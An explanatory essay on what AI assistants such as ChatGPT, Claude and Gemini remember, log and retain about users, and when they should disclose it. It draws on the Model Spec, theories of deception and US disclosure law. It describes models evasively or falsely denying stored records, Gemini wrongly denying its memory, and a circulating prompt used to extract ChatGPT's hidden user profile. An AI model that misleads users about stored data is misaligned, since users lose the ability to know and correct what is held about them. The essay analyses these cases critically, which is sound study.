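# When AI assistants should volunteer what they remember, log and retain about users

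## What an assistant keeps about its users, and what the model itself can see

An AI assistant is a program that holds conversations with people, answers their questions and increasingly carries out tasks for them. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each combines a large language model, which produces the words, with ordinary software such as databases, search tools, settings pages and filters for abuse. The company that runs the assistant is called the provider.

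Early AI assistants carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk based on a year of reverse engineering these products, Khemani (2026) says that ChatGPT in 2023 kept track of a conversation only while it lasted, and that users who wanted continuity pasted in the background by hand. Assistants now carry over a great deal, often without being asked. What an assistant should tell users about these records before they ask depends first on what the records are and which of them the model can read.

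### The kinds of record

Ruth, an invented user, plans shifts at a warehouse. She asks an assistant to help her word an email to her manager about a late report, and mentions in passing that she has had three migraines this month. She only wants help with the email, but the remark about migraines can end up in more places than she might expect.

An assistant's information about a user starts with the current conversation. Each time the model replies, it reads the conversation so far and a system prompt, which contains instructions and data that the provider places before the conversation and that the user usually does not see. The text the model can see at a given moment is its context. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word.

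The remark may also become a saved memory, a discrete note about the user kept for later conversations. ChatGPT began saving such notes in a limited test in February 2024, some at the user's request and some without being asked. They are easy to read and delete, but they become outdated. Khemani's list still had him travelling to Bengaluru when he was already in San Francisco. Providers differ on whether software should save a note like Ruth's at all. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save health information by default. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a one-time notice where Ruth could turn such saving on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* only warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

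A synthesized profile is a description of the user that software writes and rewrites from many past conversations. Khemani got ChatGPT to reveal his, which had 16 sections and almost 4,000 tokens. Rewriting on this scale loses distinctions. He had once compared Thailand and Turkey as destinations and then gone only to Thailand, but according to the profile he had travelled to both. In Ruth's case, three migraines in one month could become "chronic migraine", or the late report and the headaches together could become "struggles with deadlines". She stated neither, so each would be an inferred attribute, something the system concluded about her.

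The model may also be able to search the chat history itself. When Claude refuses to save a health note, the original conversation stays in that history. On paid plans, Claude can search all chats outside projects (separate workspaces for related material), so if Ruth later asks what she and Claude discussed about her manager, the search could also bring up her migraines.

Connected files and email give an assistant more information about its user. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on stored files and on Gmail. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a similar link between Gemini and a user's other Google apps, which is off until the user turns it on. If Ruth connected her email, the model could also see a clinic's appointment reminder. Disconnecting it would stop future access but leave in place the conversations that had already used the data,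 according to OpenAI's guidance on deleting chats. Assistants also keep gaining new sources of information. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 alone include linked bank and credit card accounts, a wider release of a feature that lets Claude see the user's screen, and monthly recaps that can draw on coding sessions.

Unlike the information described so far, which is kept for the model to use, a log is the provider's record of conversations or actions, kept whether or not the model can read it. Its retention is how long the provider keeps it, including after the user deletes it from view. If Ruth deletes her chat, it leaves her history at once and Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If she has allowed Anthropic to train on her chats, the company may hold de-identified data for up to five years. OpenAI's *Chat and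 file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified chats and for security or legal obligations. Under its March 2025 terms, Google (2025) kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, detached from the account, even when the user deleted her activity.

Providers also keep records from automated safety checks for forbidden uses. When a check flags a chat, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the check's score for up to seven. Ruth's email would be very unlikely to trigger a flag. OpenAI uses context for limited safety purposes in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory off.

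The last kind of record is the files that agents write. An agent is an assistant that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, and it often leaves notes for its own later use. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes a feature that lets Claude agents review recent sessions and choose what to store. According to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), this is difficult because an agent has to choose what to remember before it knows what comes next. An agent that drew up next month's shifts for Ruth might well write down that she avoids early starts, and why.

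### From storage to answer

None of these records changes the model. Training set its weights, the numbers inside it, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. A stored item affects an answer only indirectly. Suppose an assistant did save a note about Ruth's migraines, and three weeks later she asks it to plan a trip to a trade fair.

1. *Writing.* During the first chat, or in a background job afterwards, software turns part of the conversation into a note: "Ruth gets migraines; mornings are hard."
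2. *Storing.* A database or file holds the note under her account.
3. *Selecting.* When she opens the new chat, software picks the entries to bring in. It may take all of them or only those that seem to match her request, or it may leave the model to search.
4. *Placing in context.* Software copies the chosen text into the context, either ahead of the conversation or as the result of a search.
5. *Using.* The model writes its reply with the note in front of it. It may mention the migraines, or silently propose an afternoon train, or make nothing of them.

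An item can be lost at any step, and selection is an easy place to lose it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each task. The right rule reached the model on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. If someone had asked the model on one of the other 114 whether it had a rule for the puzzle, it could have honestly answered no, even though the system had stored one.

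Deletion has to follow the same route, and often it does not reach the end. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on systems that carry information from one session to the next. They point out that a deleted fact can survive in a summary that software computed earlier. By their coding, 269 of the works deal with retrieving stored items, 66 with forgetting them and 88 with auditing, which means working out afterwards which records led to an action. These counts measure research attention, not what commercial products do. Researchers have put much more effort into retrieving a fact like Ruth's migraines for an answer than into deleting it or showing later that it affected the answer.

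### A profile in every chat, or a search on demand

The selection step also affects how much the user can notice. In September 2025, ChatGPT placed details from earlier conversations at the start of every new one, while Claude started each chat blank. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, checked this by asking Claude to list its tools, and found two relevant ones: one searched past conversations by topic, and the other fetched recent ones by date. Claude called them when it needed history, and each call appeared on the screen. Willison, a software developer who had complained about ChatGPT's "memory dossier", valued this because he could see when old material entered the context and what it was.

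Under the search design, Ruth's migraines would stay out of a chat about recipes unless the model searched for them, and she would see the search. A preloaded profile gives the model that information before she types anything, and she sees no sign of it during the conversation. With search, however, a model that fails to look up the migraines will plan a 6 a.m. train for her without taking them into account. A profile avoids that, but it adds text for the model to process in every conversation, whether or not the text is relevant.

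On 11 September 2025, the day Khemani published his account of Claude's search-only design, Anthropic announced a second kind of memory. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reports that Claude would now remember preferences and projects without being prompted, at first only for Team and Enterprise subscribers. This memory was a synthesized profile that was refreshed every 24 hours and that users could open in settings. From his own observations, Khemani puts the profile at about 1,000 tokens and ChatGPT's at about 4,000, refreshed every few days. Neither company has documented these figures. ChatGPT added a tool for searching past chats, and by mid-2026 both products combined a running profile with search.

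Anthropic changed the design of Claude's memory again in August 2026. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the new version, which replaces the daily summary with short topic files that Claude writes during the chat. The same memory now extends to Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing over longer tasks. Some Enterprise customers still have the daily summary. Deleting a conversation under the daily summary also removed its contents from the profile, whereas under the new design the memories remain until the user deletes them separately.

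### What the model cannot see

A model can draw on what it learned in training and what is currently in its context. Neither normally includes the provider's logs, safety scores, or the date on which a server will erase a deleted chat. Suppose Ruth, who uses Claude's default settings, asks whether there is any record of what she said about her health. Claude may find no note, because it declined to save one. If it answers that no record exists, that is true of its context, but the company still has the chat. An accurate answer would say that Claude can see no health note, that the earlier conversation may still be in her history, and that the provider's retention rules determine what else is kept.

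A provider can write those rules into the system prompt or let the model look up the current help page. Otherwise the model relies on its training data, and the rules change faster than models do. Its confident answers about retention then deserve some suspicion, even if the model is honest. A model that had learned how Claude's memory worked in early 2026 would tell Ruth that deleting the chat removes the migraines from memory, which is now false for most users. Under Google's March 2025 terms, chats that took place with activity-saving off would stay with the account for up to 72 hours. Google (2026) adds, in a version dated 5 May, that with the setting off it still uses chats to respond to users and to protect them, Google and the public, with help from human reviewers.

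### Four places to tell the user

A provider can inform Ruth through its privacy policy and related help pages, a settings page, a marker beside the answer, or the model's replies. These channels differ in how much they can cover and in whether she will see the information when she needs it.

Only the policy, of the four, can cover everything, including logs and safety scores that the model never sees. Anthropic publishes its seven-year limit for those scores on a policy page. But a policy is written for users in general, so Ruth can't learn from it whether a filter flagged her chat. She is also unlikely to open it while writing to her manager.

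A settings page shows information about the individual user. Claude's lists each topic file and lets the user edit or delete it. But what the user reads there may differ from what the model reads. According to Khemani, the profile page that ChatGPT added in June 2026 shows a model-written summary of the underlying profile, which is itself a summary of the user's conversations. OpenAI confirms that its memory summary may leave out details.

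Both of those require the user to go looking. Proactive disclosure, which means telling the user about a record without being asked, needs one of the other two. The software around the model produces markers, such as Claude's visible search call, its links back to the chats it drew on, and the Sources label that may appear under a ChatGPT answer. Markers can also appear when something is saved. If Ruth lets Claude remember sensitive topics, a notice appears above the message box each time it stores one. If an outdated mobile app cannot show the notice, Claude does not store the item. This makes storage depend on disclosure, which is a stronger guarantee than a promise in a policy. Most markers are less closely tied to the record, and OpenAI acknowledges that Sources may not show every factor behind a response.

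An explanation from the model itself is the most flexible of the four and the least dependable. Google says only that Gemini will "try to reference or explain" what it took from connected apps, and invites users to ask when it does not. A model can fit the disclosure to the conversation, which a settings page cannot do. While planning the trade fair, it might write that it chose an afternoon train because Ruth had mentioned migraines in an earlier chat, and she could reply that the migraines have stopped. It can write this only if the note about her migraines is in its context, and it may still misstate where the note came from. The explanation would also mention her migraines on a screen that she may be sharing with a colleague.

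## When staying silent becomes deception: OpenAI's Model Spec and the older debate

Whether a model tells Ruth why it chose the afternoon train depends partly on how its provider trained it to talk about what it knows. OpenAI publishes its rules for this in the Model Spec, a long document that uses principles and short sample exchanges to describe how its models should behave. The first version appeared in May 2024, and the 29 October 2026 version is the eighth, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026).

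The Spec covers only the model, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory among the product features outside it. The Spec's rules therefore apply to what a model says about a saved note, but not to whether ChatGPT saves the note or shows a label beside the answer.

### Honesty and confidentiality in October 2025

In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) says that by default the model should not mislead anyone, either by deliberately making false statements or by withholding facts that "would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". OpenAI calls such withholding a lie of omission. It also asks the model to be forthright, which means volunteering information the user would want. The model should be open about its knowledge, capabilities and actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential".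 If the full account is long, the model should give the main points and offer the rest on request. Ruth could easily be surprised if an assistant moved her train to the afternoon because of a remark about migraines that she had forgotten making.

Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule. Honesty has the lower "user" level, so an explicit instruction from OpenAI, a developer or the user can override it, though hints in the context cannot. In one sample exchange, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep that from users. When a user asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure, and OpenAI marks this as correct. By the same reasoning, a company that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model could tell it to claim not to know about the notes it keeps. OpenAI warns that misleading people this way may break its usage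 policies, but it relies on those policies, not the model, for enforcement. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity or related principles.

In the Model Spec, confidentiality can outrank honesty. Under a root-level rule, the model must protect privileged information, which may include system prompts and private files. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and the release of confidential information. Its examples use a system prompt that forbids the word "delve" and declares this instruction strictly confidential. If a user asks whether the instructions mention "delve", the model should refuse to answer, as it would whatever they contained. If the user then quotes the start of the instruction and asks whether the model recognizes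 it, a refusal would reveal the secret, so the model should answer as if it had never seen the text. If pressed for a yes or no, it should say no. OpenAI permits such lies only to protect instructions that someone has explicitly marked confidential, and thinks the situation is extremely unlikely in normal use.

The ranking matters for memory because a preloaded profile reaches the model before the conversation, as the provider's instructions do. OpenAI tells the model to lean towards confidentiality when a message carries no label. A model that has learned to keep everything in its system prompt confidential might therefore withhold Ruth's profile from her, even though she already knows about her migraines and the rule is evidently meant to protect other things. A provider could reduce that risk by adding one line saying that the user may see the profile.

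Two other examples concern information that affects an answer without being mentioned. In one, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. OpenAI considers it misleading to give the distance in kilometres without mentioning the conflict. In the other, a user asks for the roster of "the giants", and the model's memory indicates that the user is a fan of the San Francisco baseball team. The model may list the San Francisco players without explaining why it chose that team. The difference is probably that the baseball fan gets what he wanted and can see at once which team the model chose, while the other user asked for miles and got kilometres.

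### What the October 2026 version added

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new Model Spec section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", in August 2026. The larger revision came on 29 October, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a structure based on five values, one of them honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that in practice this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new document close to the old one in philosophy and practice.

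The main addition on memory is a section called "Consider context carefully". According to 日本時事新聞, it requires the model to distinguish what a user said from what the model inferred, and forbids unsupported claims about what the system has saved, deleted or forgotten. That would rule out telling Ruth that no record of her health exists merely because the model can see none. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model should answer questions about its use of context completely and correctly.

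The duty to volunteer is more conditional. The model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available", and should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or unsuitable for the audience. Where something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user when a payee's bank details have changed. Mowshowitz reads the section as telling the model to work context in silently or naturally when it can. These instructions don't settle the case of Ruth's train. The choice is minor and easy to change, which favours silence, but the reason for it is medical and therefore sensitive, which favours stating the assumption or asking.

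Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The example of a pregnant user, which KIberblick describes, has this weakness. Hardly anyone would dispute that a draft to her colleagues must not reveal the pregnancy she mentioned to the model in an earlier chat. It would be harder to say whether the model should tell her that it recommended a different hotel because she was pregnant.

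OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so an explicit instruction can now override it. A new root-level rule forbids the model from hiding relevant information from the people authorized to oversee it.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. In its own tests, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the whole Spec, not honesty alone, and the tests came before the new memory section.

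### Lying, deceiving and keeping someone in the dark

OpenAI's phrase "lie of omission" combines things that philosophers distinguish. Chisholm and Feehan (1977), in *The Intent to Deceive*, identify eight ways to deceive. A deceiver can affect another person's beliefs in four ways, and can either cause each effect or let it happen. The table applies their scheme to Ruth, with invented examples. The falsehood is that the assistant has no information about her health.

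| Effect on Ruth | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| She comes to believe the falsehood | The assistant tells her it starts every chat blank | It lets her conclude this from an outdated help page |
| She goes on believing it | It reassures her when she starts to wonder | It reads her remark that it knows nothing about her and does not correct it |
| She stops believing the truth | It persuades her that she deleted the note | It lets her persuade herself that she did |
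| She never learns the truth | It steers her away from the settings page | It never mentions the note |

The bottom right-hand cell is disputed. If it counts as deception, an assistant that intentionally leaves Ruth unaware of a note deceives her, even if she has never thought about the matter. Mahon (2007), in *A Definition of Deceiving*, holds the narrower view that a deceiver intentionally causes someone to have or keep a false belief by bringing about evidence for it. On this view, someone who merely lacks a true belief is not deceived, though her ignorance may still be bad for her.

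Carson (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, defines withholding information as failing to offer information that would help someone form true beliefs or correct false ones. This is usually not deception, but it can become deception when there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide the information. Carson's example is a tax adviser who keeps quiet about an exemption that would save a client a good deal of money. A stranger who knew of the exemption and said nothing would only be withholding information.

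None of these philosophers would call the adviser's silence a lie, because they all think a lie requires a statement. For assistants, it therefore helps to distinguish withholding from misleading omission. An assistant misleads by omission when it leaves something out in order to create or sustain a false belief in the user, and it withholds when it leaves something out without that purpose. The October 2025 Spec uses one label for both, although its reference to the user's "understanding of the truth" suggests that OpenAI is mainly concerned with misleading omission.

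All three accounts of deception depend on intention, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. Park, Goldstein, O'Gara and colleagues (2024), in *AI Deception*, avoid the problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Under that definition, an investigator can look at what a model's replies lead people to believe and whether the pattern serves a goal other than the truth. The intentions of the provider's staff matter too, since an engineer who writes "never mention the profile" into a system prompt has intentions in the ordinary sense.

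### A list of conditions from American law

Courts have had to decide when silence is as bad as a false statement, because sellers often know things that buyers do not. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarizes US law, addressed this question for business transactions in section 551 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977). A party who fails to disclose a fact is liable as if he had denied it, but only if he had a duty to speak, and the section lists five situations that create this duty. Ruth is unlikely to have a legal claim over a train, but each of the five situations has a counterpart in her dealings with an assistant.

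1. *A relation of trust.* One party must disclose what the other is entitled to know because of a fiduciary relationship, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary, or a similar relation of confidence. Ruth may confide in an assistant that advises her every day, although a court might not put that relationship in the same class.
2. *A half-truth.* A party who has said something partial or ambiguous must add what is necessary to stop it misleading. If the assistant tells Ruth that it remembers her job title, and leaves out her health, she may take the job title to be the whole list.
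3. *A statement that is no longer true.* Someone who learns that an earlier statement has become false or misleading must correct it. The assurance that deleting a Claude chat also clears it from memory became false for most users in August 2026, and someone who deletes a chat in reliance on it needs a correction.
4. *A casual falsehood that someone is about to rely on.* A speaker may say something false without expecting anyone to act on it, and then discover that the other party is about to. An assistant might claim during a role-play that it forgets everything at midnight. If Ruth later cites this as her reason for describing a diagnosis, it should tell her the truth.
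5. *A basic mistake that the other party can see.* A party must correct a mistake about a fact basic to the transaction if he knows of it and the other would reasonably expect him to, given their relationship, the customs of the trade or other circumstances. If Ruth types "you won't remember this, so I'll be frank", she has stated the mistake herself.

The Institute did not require people to share everything they know. In one of its illustrations, a violin expert buys a Stradivarius for $100 from a second-hand shop without telling the shopkeeper what it is. The expert has no duty to disclose this, because the shopkeeper could have had the violin examined and requiring disclosure would take away the reward for expertise.

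A hidden profile is a different kind of advantage, because the provider made the record and Ruth may be unable to examine it. In *Stambovsky v. Ackley* (1991), a buyer from New York City did not know that the seller had publicized the house as haunted. A New York appeals court refused him damages for fraud but let him seek to cancel the purchase, because the seller had created the condition and a careful buyer was unlikely to discover it. These reasons may both be true of an assistant's profile. ChatGPT's memory page may omit details, so even a diligent user cannot be sure of seeing everything the model reads.

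### Five replies about one note

Suppose a model has the note "Ruth gets migraines; mornings are hard" in its context and therefore chooses a 2 p.m. train for her. It could tell her why or say nothing. If she then asks, "Why the afternoon? Is that based on something about me?", it could decline to answer, evade the question or deny that it knows anything about her.

If the model volunteers what it remembers, it gives the migraines as its reason, and Ruth can correct the note or ask for an earlier train. The reply can still mislead if the model gets the source wrong. If the profile contains "chronic migraine", which the system inferred, the model should not tell Ruth that she described herself that way. The half-truth condition also applies. "The only thing I remember about you is the migraines" would be false if the profile also contained "struggles with deadlines".

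Suppose the assistant uses the note without mentioning it. If Ruth already knows about the note, or would have chosen the afternoon anyway, nobody has misled her. If she has no view about what the assistant remembers, it has kept her ignorant, and Mahon would disagree with Chisholm and Feehan about whether that is deception. If she has told the assistant she believes it remembers nothing between chats, its silence sustains that false belief. It also matters whether the reason for choosing the train is material, meaning that knowing it would probably change what the user says, does or permits. The reason is material if the later train makes her miss the opening of the fair.

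Declining to discuss the note ("I can't go into what I have about you") creates no false belief about it, and may even make Ruth suspect that it exists. OpenAI's 2025 ranking of outcomes put this second, well ahead of any lie. But the information is about her, and the October 2026 rules call for a complete and correct answer to such a question. A refusal is easier to defend if a colleague can see the screen and the model adds that she can read the note in settings later.

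*Answering evasively.* "Afternoon trains are usually less crowded" may be true and is not a lie, but she asked for the reason and will assume this is it. Besides leaving something out, the model has given her evidence for a false belief, so even Mahon's narrow definition could cover the reply. OpenAI's example of a "lie of omission", in which the model acts as if it had never seen a sentence from its instructions, is evasive in the same way.

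A false denial wrongly states that no record exists or that none was used, as in "No, I don't have any information about your health." If the note is in its context, the model is contradicting something it can read. Google's Gemini gave false answers of this kind about its own memory. If the selection step had left the note out, the same answer would be an honest mistake, but Ruth would still end up with the same false belief. Saying "I can't see a note about your health, though there may be one" avoids both errors.

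### How much the holder of a profile owes

Many people hold themselves to a strict duty not to deceive and a looser duty to volunteer what they know. The same arrangement suits an assistant, which can always avoid deceiving by refusing to answer but can't always tell users everything. A user's profile can run to thousands of tokens, which is too much to recite before every recipe. Volunteering information must also sometimes give way to other people's privacy, or to the user's wish not to be reminded of an illness. Neither justifies a false denial, because refusing to answer would protect those interests just as well.

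The strict duty to answer truthfully also makes the looser duty to volunteer information tolerable. The assistant need not raise every detail if Ruth can ask about the ones that interest her and rely on the answers. She would have to demand full disclosure every time if the assistant might deny what it has, because asking about particular details would be useless.

This argument assumes that Ruth knows there is something to ask about. A stranger who overhears her talking about migraines on a train need not tell her he heard. An assistant is in a different position if it wrote the remark down, kept it for months and now shapes its advice around it, and Ruth may have no reason to suspect any of this. The looser duty is hardest to defend when the profile is secret.

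*Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), by the legal scholar Jack Balkin, presents a theory that supports this objection. Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive facts because people depend on them, so the law requires them to handle those facts with care, keep them confidential and not use them against the client. Balkin argues that many online companies are in a comparable position because they know a great deal about their users, invite their trust and operate in ways users cannot see. He would make these companies "information fiduciaries", whose duties would generally be lighter than a doctor's and would depend on the service and what its users reasonably expect.

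An assistant that plans Ruth's travel and drafts letters to her manager is closer to a professional adviser than the social networks and search engines Balkin was considering in 2016 were. Agency law, a related field, imposes a duty close to forthrightness, which suggests what such an assistant could be expected to disclose. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), someone who acts on another person's behalf must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that person would want, unless a superior duty to someone else prevents it.

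Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that the proposal would work. Company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. They also think the comparison with doctors fails for a business that earns its money from targeted advertising, since a doctor who earned most of his income by helping others market things to his patients would not seem loyal to them. They worry that the proposal would draw attention away from stronger measures against the companies' market power. Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, answers the point about shareholders by noting that directors must pursue profit within the law, so they would have to comply if the law made companies loyal to their users.

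Balkin's answer seems right about directors, but it does not remove the incentive to read the duty as narrowly as possible. OpenAI makes a similar, voluntary promise in the Spec to shape its models' answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A company can rewrite its own promise, which a legal duty would prevent.

The case for telling Ruth about her profile does not depend on who wins this dispute. Khan and Pozen mainly doubt that fiduciary law can restrain companies that profit from their users' data, which is a much larger task than getting an assistant to mention a note. The provider created the profile, Ruth cannot fully inspect it, and she may reasonably believe it doesn't exist. Those facts support a firm duty to make sure she knows the assistant keeps a profile and can use it. The looser duty is reasonable for each later use of the profile, which is a smaller matter.

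### A test for when to speak

The October 2025 Spec tells the model to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. A similar comparison can help with disclosure. As an illustration, let *p* be the chance that the user is unaware of the record or its use, *s* what silence would cost an unaware user on average, and *c* the cost of interrupting. The assistant should speak when

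*p* × *s* > *c*.

We can measure *s* and *c* in minutes of the user's time. Suppose the 2 p.m. train would make Ruth miss the opening of the trade fair, a loss she values at an hour. There is one chance in four that her migraines have stopped and that she would prefer the morning train. If she is unaware, silence therefore loses her 15 minutes on average, which is *s*. If the chance that she is unaware, *p*, is 60%, then *p* × *s* is 9 minutes. Reading one more sentence takes her 15 seconds, so *c* is 0.25 minutes. That is less than 9 minutes, so the assistant should explain its choice. It could stay silent only if *p* were below 0.25 ÷ 15, or one in sixty, which means being more than 98% sure that she already knows.

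The table changes the circumstances. All the numbers are invented.

| Situation | *p* | *s* (minutes) | *p* × *s* | *c* (minutes) | Speak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe in metric units, because she once asked for them | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | No |
| The afternoon train, with Ruth alone | 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 0.25 | Yes |
| The same train, with a colleague watching her screen | 0.6 | 15 | 9 | 30 | Not now |
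| The same train a month later, after an earlier explanation | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | No |
| "Chronic migraine" on an insurance form, with a colleague watching | 0.8 | 600 | 480 | 30 | Yes |

Interrupting Ruth while she is sharing her screen has a serious drawback, because she might give up half an hour to keep a colleague from learning about her migraines. The assistant can offer both trains without giving the reason, and explain later. It is justified in speaking up about the insurance form even on a shared screen, because an inferred attribute that she never stated could take ten hours to correct. It can limit the embarrassment by asking her to check the health section in private before she submits the form.

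The test can go wrong if the assistant applies it to one chat at a time. Suppose the profile affects 300 of Ruth's chats in a year, and silence wastes 0.1 minutes of her time in each if she is unaware of the profile. With *p* at 0.6, the expected loss per chat is 0.06 minutes, too little to justify an interruption, so the assistant never mentions the profile. The expected loss over the year is 18 minutes, and one 15-second notice at the start could have prevented most of it. For a record that the assistant uses often, *s* should therefore include the time lost across all the later uses that a notice would tell her about.

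The formula compares speaking with silence, so it cannot justify a false denial. Once Ruth has asked, answering hardly interrupts her, so *c* falls close to zero unless someone else is watching.

The estimates are a bigger problem. A model has little evidence about what Ruth knows, and her losses are hard to measure outside an invented example. The provider also has a stake in the result, since a user who learns about a profile may switch it off. If the company counts that as part of the cost of interrupting, an assistant following the test will stay silent in the cases where disclosure matters most to the user. *c* should include only costs to Ruth and to other people whose privacy is at stake. For health and other sensitive subjects, requiring the assistant always to say when it uses an inferred attribute may be safer than relying on estimates, even though it will sometimes tell Ruth what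 she already knows.

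## How ChatGPT tells users about its memory

OpenAI's Model Spec covers what a model says, but ChatGPT's users also learn about its memory from notices, labels and settings pages. OpenAI has changed these several times since 2024, usually because it had changed the memory itself. At first, ChatGPT kept a short list of notes that the user could read in full. It now draws on far more information, and shows the user a summary of that information and a partial list of what it used in an answer.

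### Saved memories and the "Memory updated" notice

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a limited test of saved memories on 13 February. In one of its examples, a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card. Paying subscribers outside Europe and South Korea got the feature that spring, according to VentureBeat's *How to use ChatGPT's new memory feature, temporary chats and chat history*.

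Willison (2024) found that OpenAI had added a tool called "bio" to ChatGPT's system prompt. When the model sent text to this tool, the software stored the text, listed it in settings and added it to the context of the user's later conversations.

OpenAI's original announcement didn't mention any notice to users when ChatGPT saved a memory. By September 2024, when free users also had memory, OpenAI had added one in response to feedback from the test. The words "Memory updated" appeared in the chat, and users could hover over them to reach the full list of memories. It seems that at least some testers had found a settings page insufficient.

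If ChatGPT had saved a note about Ruth's migraines while she was writing to her manager, she would have seen "Memory updated" moments after typing the remark and could have deleted the note before it affected anything. But ChatGPT showed this notice only when it saved a memory, not when it used one. If the note had led ChatGPT to suggest an afternoon train three weeks later, no label would have linked the suggestion to the note.

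OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked, so in principle ChatGPT should not have saved this note. OpenAI's descriptions of what ChatGPT saves unasked disagree. *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* defines saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". OpenAI's main help page also includes details that ChatGPT saves because they seem useful. A user who read only the narrower definition would wrongly conclude that a passing remark could not be on her list of saved memories.

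### Chat history, without a list to read

On 10 April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for Plus and Pro subscribers. Free users got a lighter version on 3 June. VentureBeat reported that the feature was on by default and that settings would show saved memories but not what ChatGPT took from old chats. The feature stayed off for people who had already opted out of memory.

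OpenAI announced the change inside the product. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI prepares reasoning slider and memory update for ChatGPT users* describes a pop-up in the web app that invited users to try the prompt "Describe me based on all our chats. Make it catchy." According to Learn Prompting's *OpenAI's Memory Improvements for ChatGPT*, free users saw a pop-up that led straight to their memory settings. Users could learn from these pop-ups that the feature existed, but not what ChatGPT had concluded about them, and OpenAI suggested they ask ChatGPT to find that out.

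Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told his followers that many people would love the memory feature. He did not want it himself, because earlier conversations might lead an assistant he used for work to "subtly change its answers". Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, worried that ChatGPT would think less of him for a beginner's programming question he had asked seven months earlier. Users could not easily detect either effect from the answers alone.

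### The profile that Rehberger and Willison found

Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes first noticing the new memory when he uploaded a photo of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The resulting image had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. ChatGPT disclosed its use of memory when he asked, but he asked only because the sign was so conspicuous.

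Another effect was much harder to see. Willison was testing how well o3, an OpenAI model, could work out where a photo was taken. He gave it an ambiguous picture of his neighbourhood, then realized that it could tell from his earlier chats which town he was in, and had to run the experiment again. A correct guess looks the same whether the model worked it out from the landscape or read it in a profile. The use of memory was material here because it changed what he could conclude from the answer.

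Willison at first assumed that ChatGPT searched old conversations as needed. By his account, the security researcher Johann Rehberger investigated and found that it instead preloaded a detailed, frequently updated summary profile of the user. Willison then used a prompt circulating online to ask the model to copy out, word for word, everything under four headings, such as "Helpful User Insights".

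The reply contained long paragraphs about Willison's programming, his research on the energy use of AI, his cooking and his fondness for pelicans, many with the months in which he had discussed them. Twelve technical entries followed, including his phone model, the age of his account (237 weeks) and a rating of his last 121 messages, of which 30 had "good interaction quality" and 9 had "bad". A model can invent text when someone asks it to reveal its instructions, but this text closely matched Willison's interests, and Rehberger's investigation supports the same account of the design.

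Willison objected to losing control over the context, because he thinks good prompting is largely a matter of deciding exactly what goes into it. With saved memories, he could read the notes and delete the unhelpful ones. The profile added material without his permission, and his experiments with costumed dogs might now affect his serious work. He still thought the selection of material showed "quite good taste", and he accepted that many people had always assumed chatbots remembered them.

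When he asked ChatGPT how to opt out, it could not explain how. He eventually worked out that he could turn the feature off or archive individual chats to keep them out of the profile. In August 2025 OpenAI released the setting he had asked for, which confines memory to one project.

Ruth has less reason than Willison to care exactly what a prompt contains, but she would find it harder to discover the profile. The prompt that revealed it used the profile's internal headings, which few users would have known.
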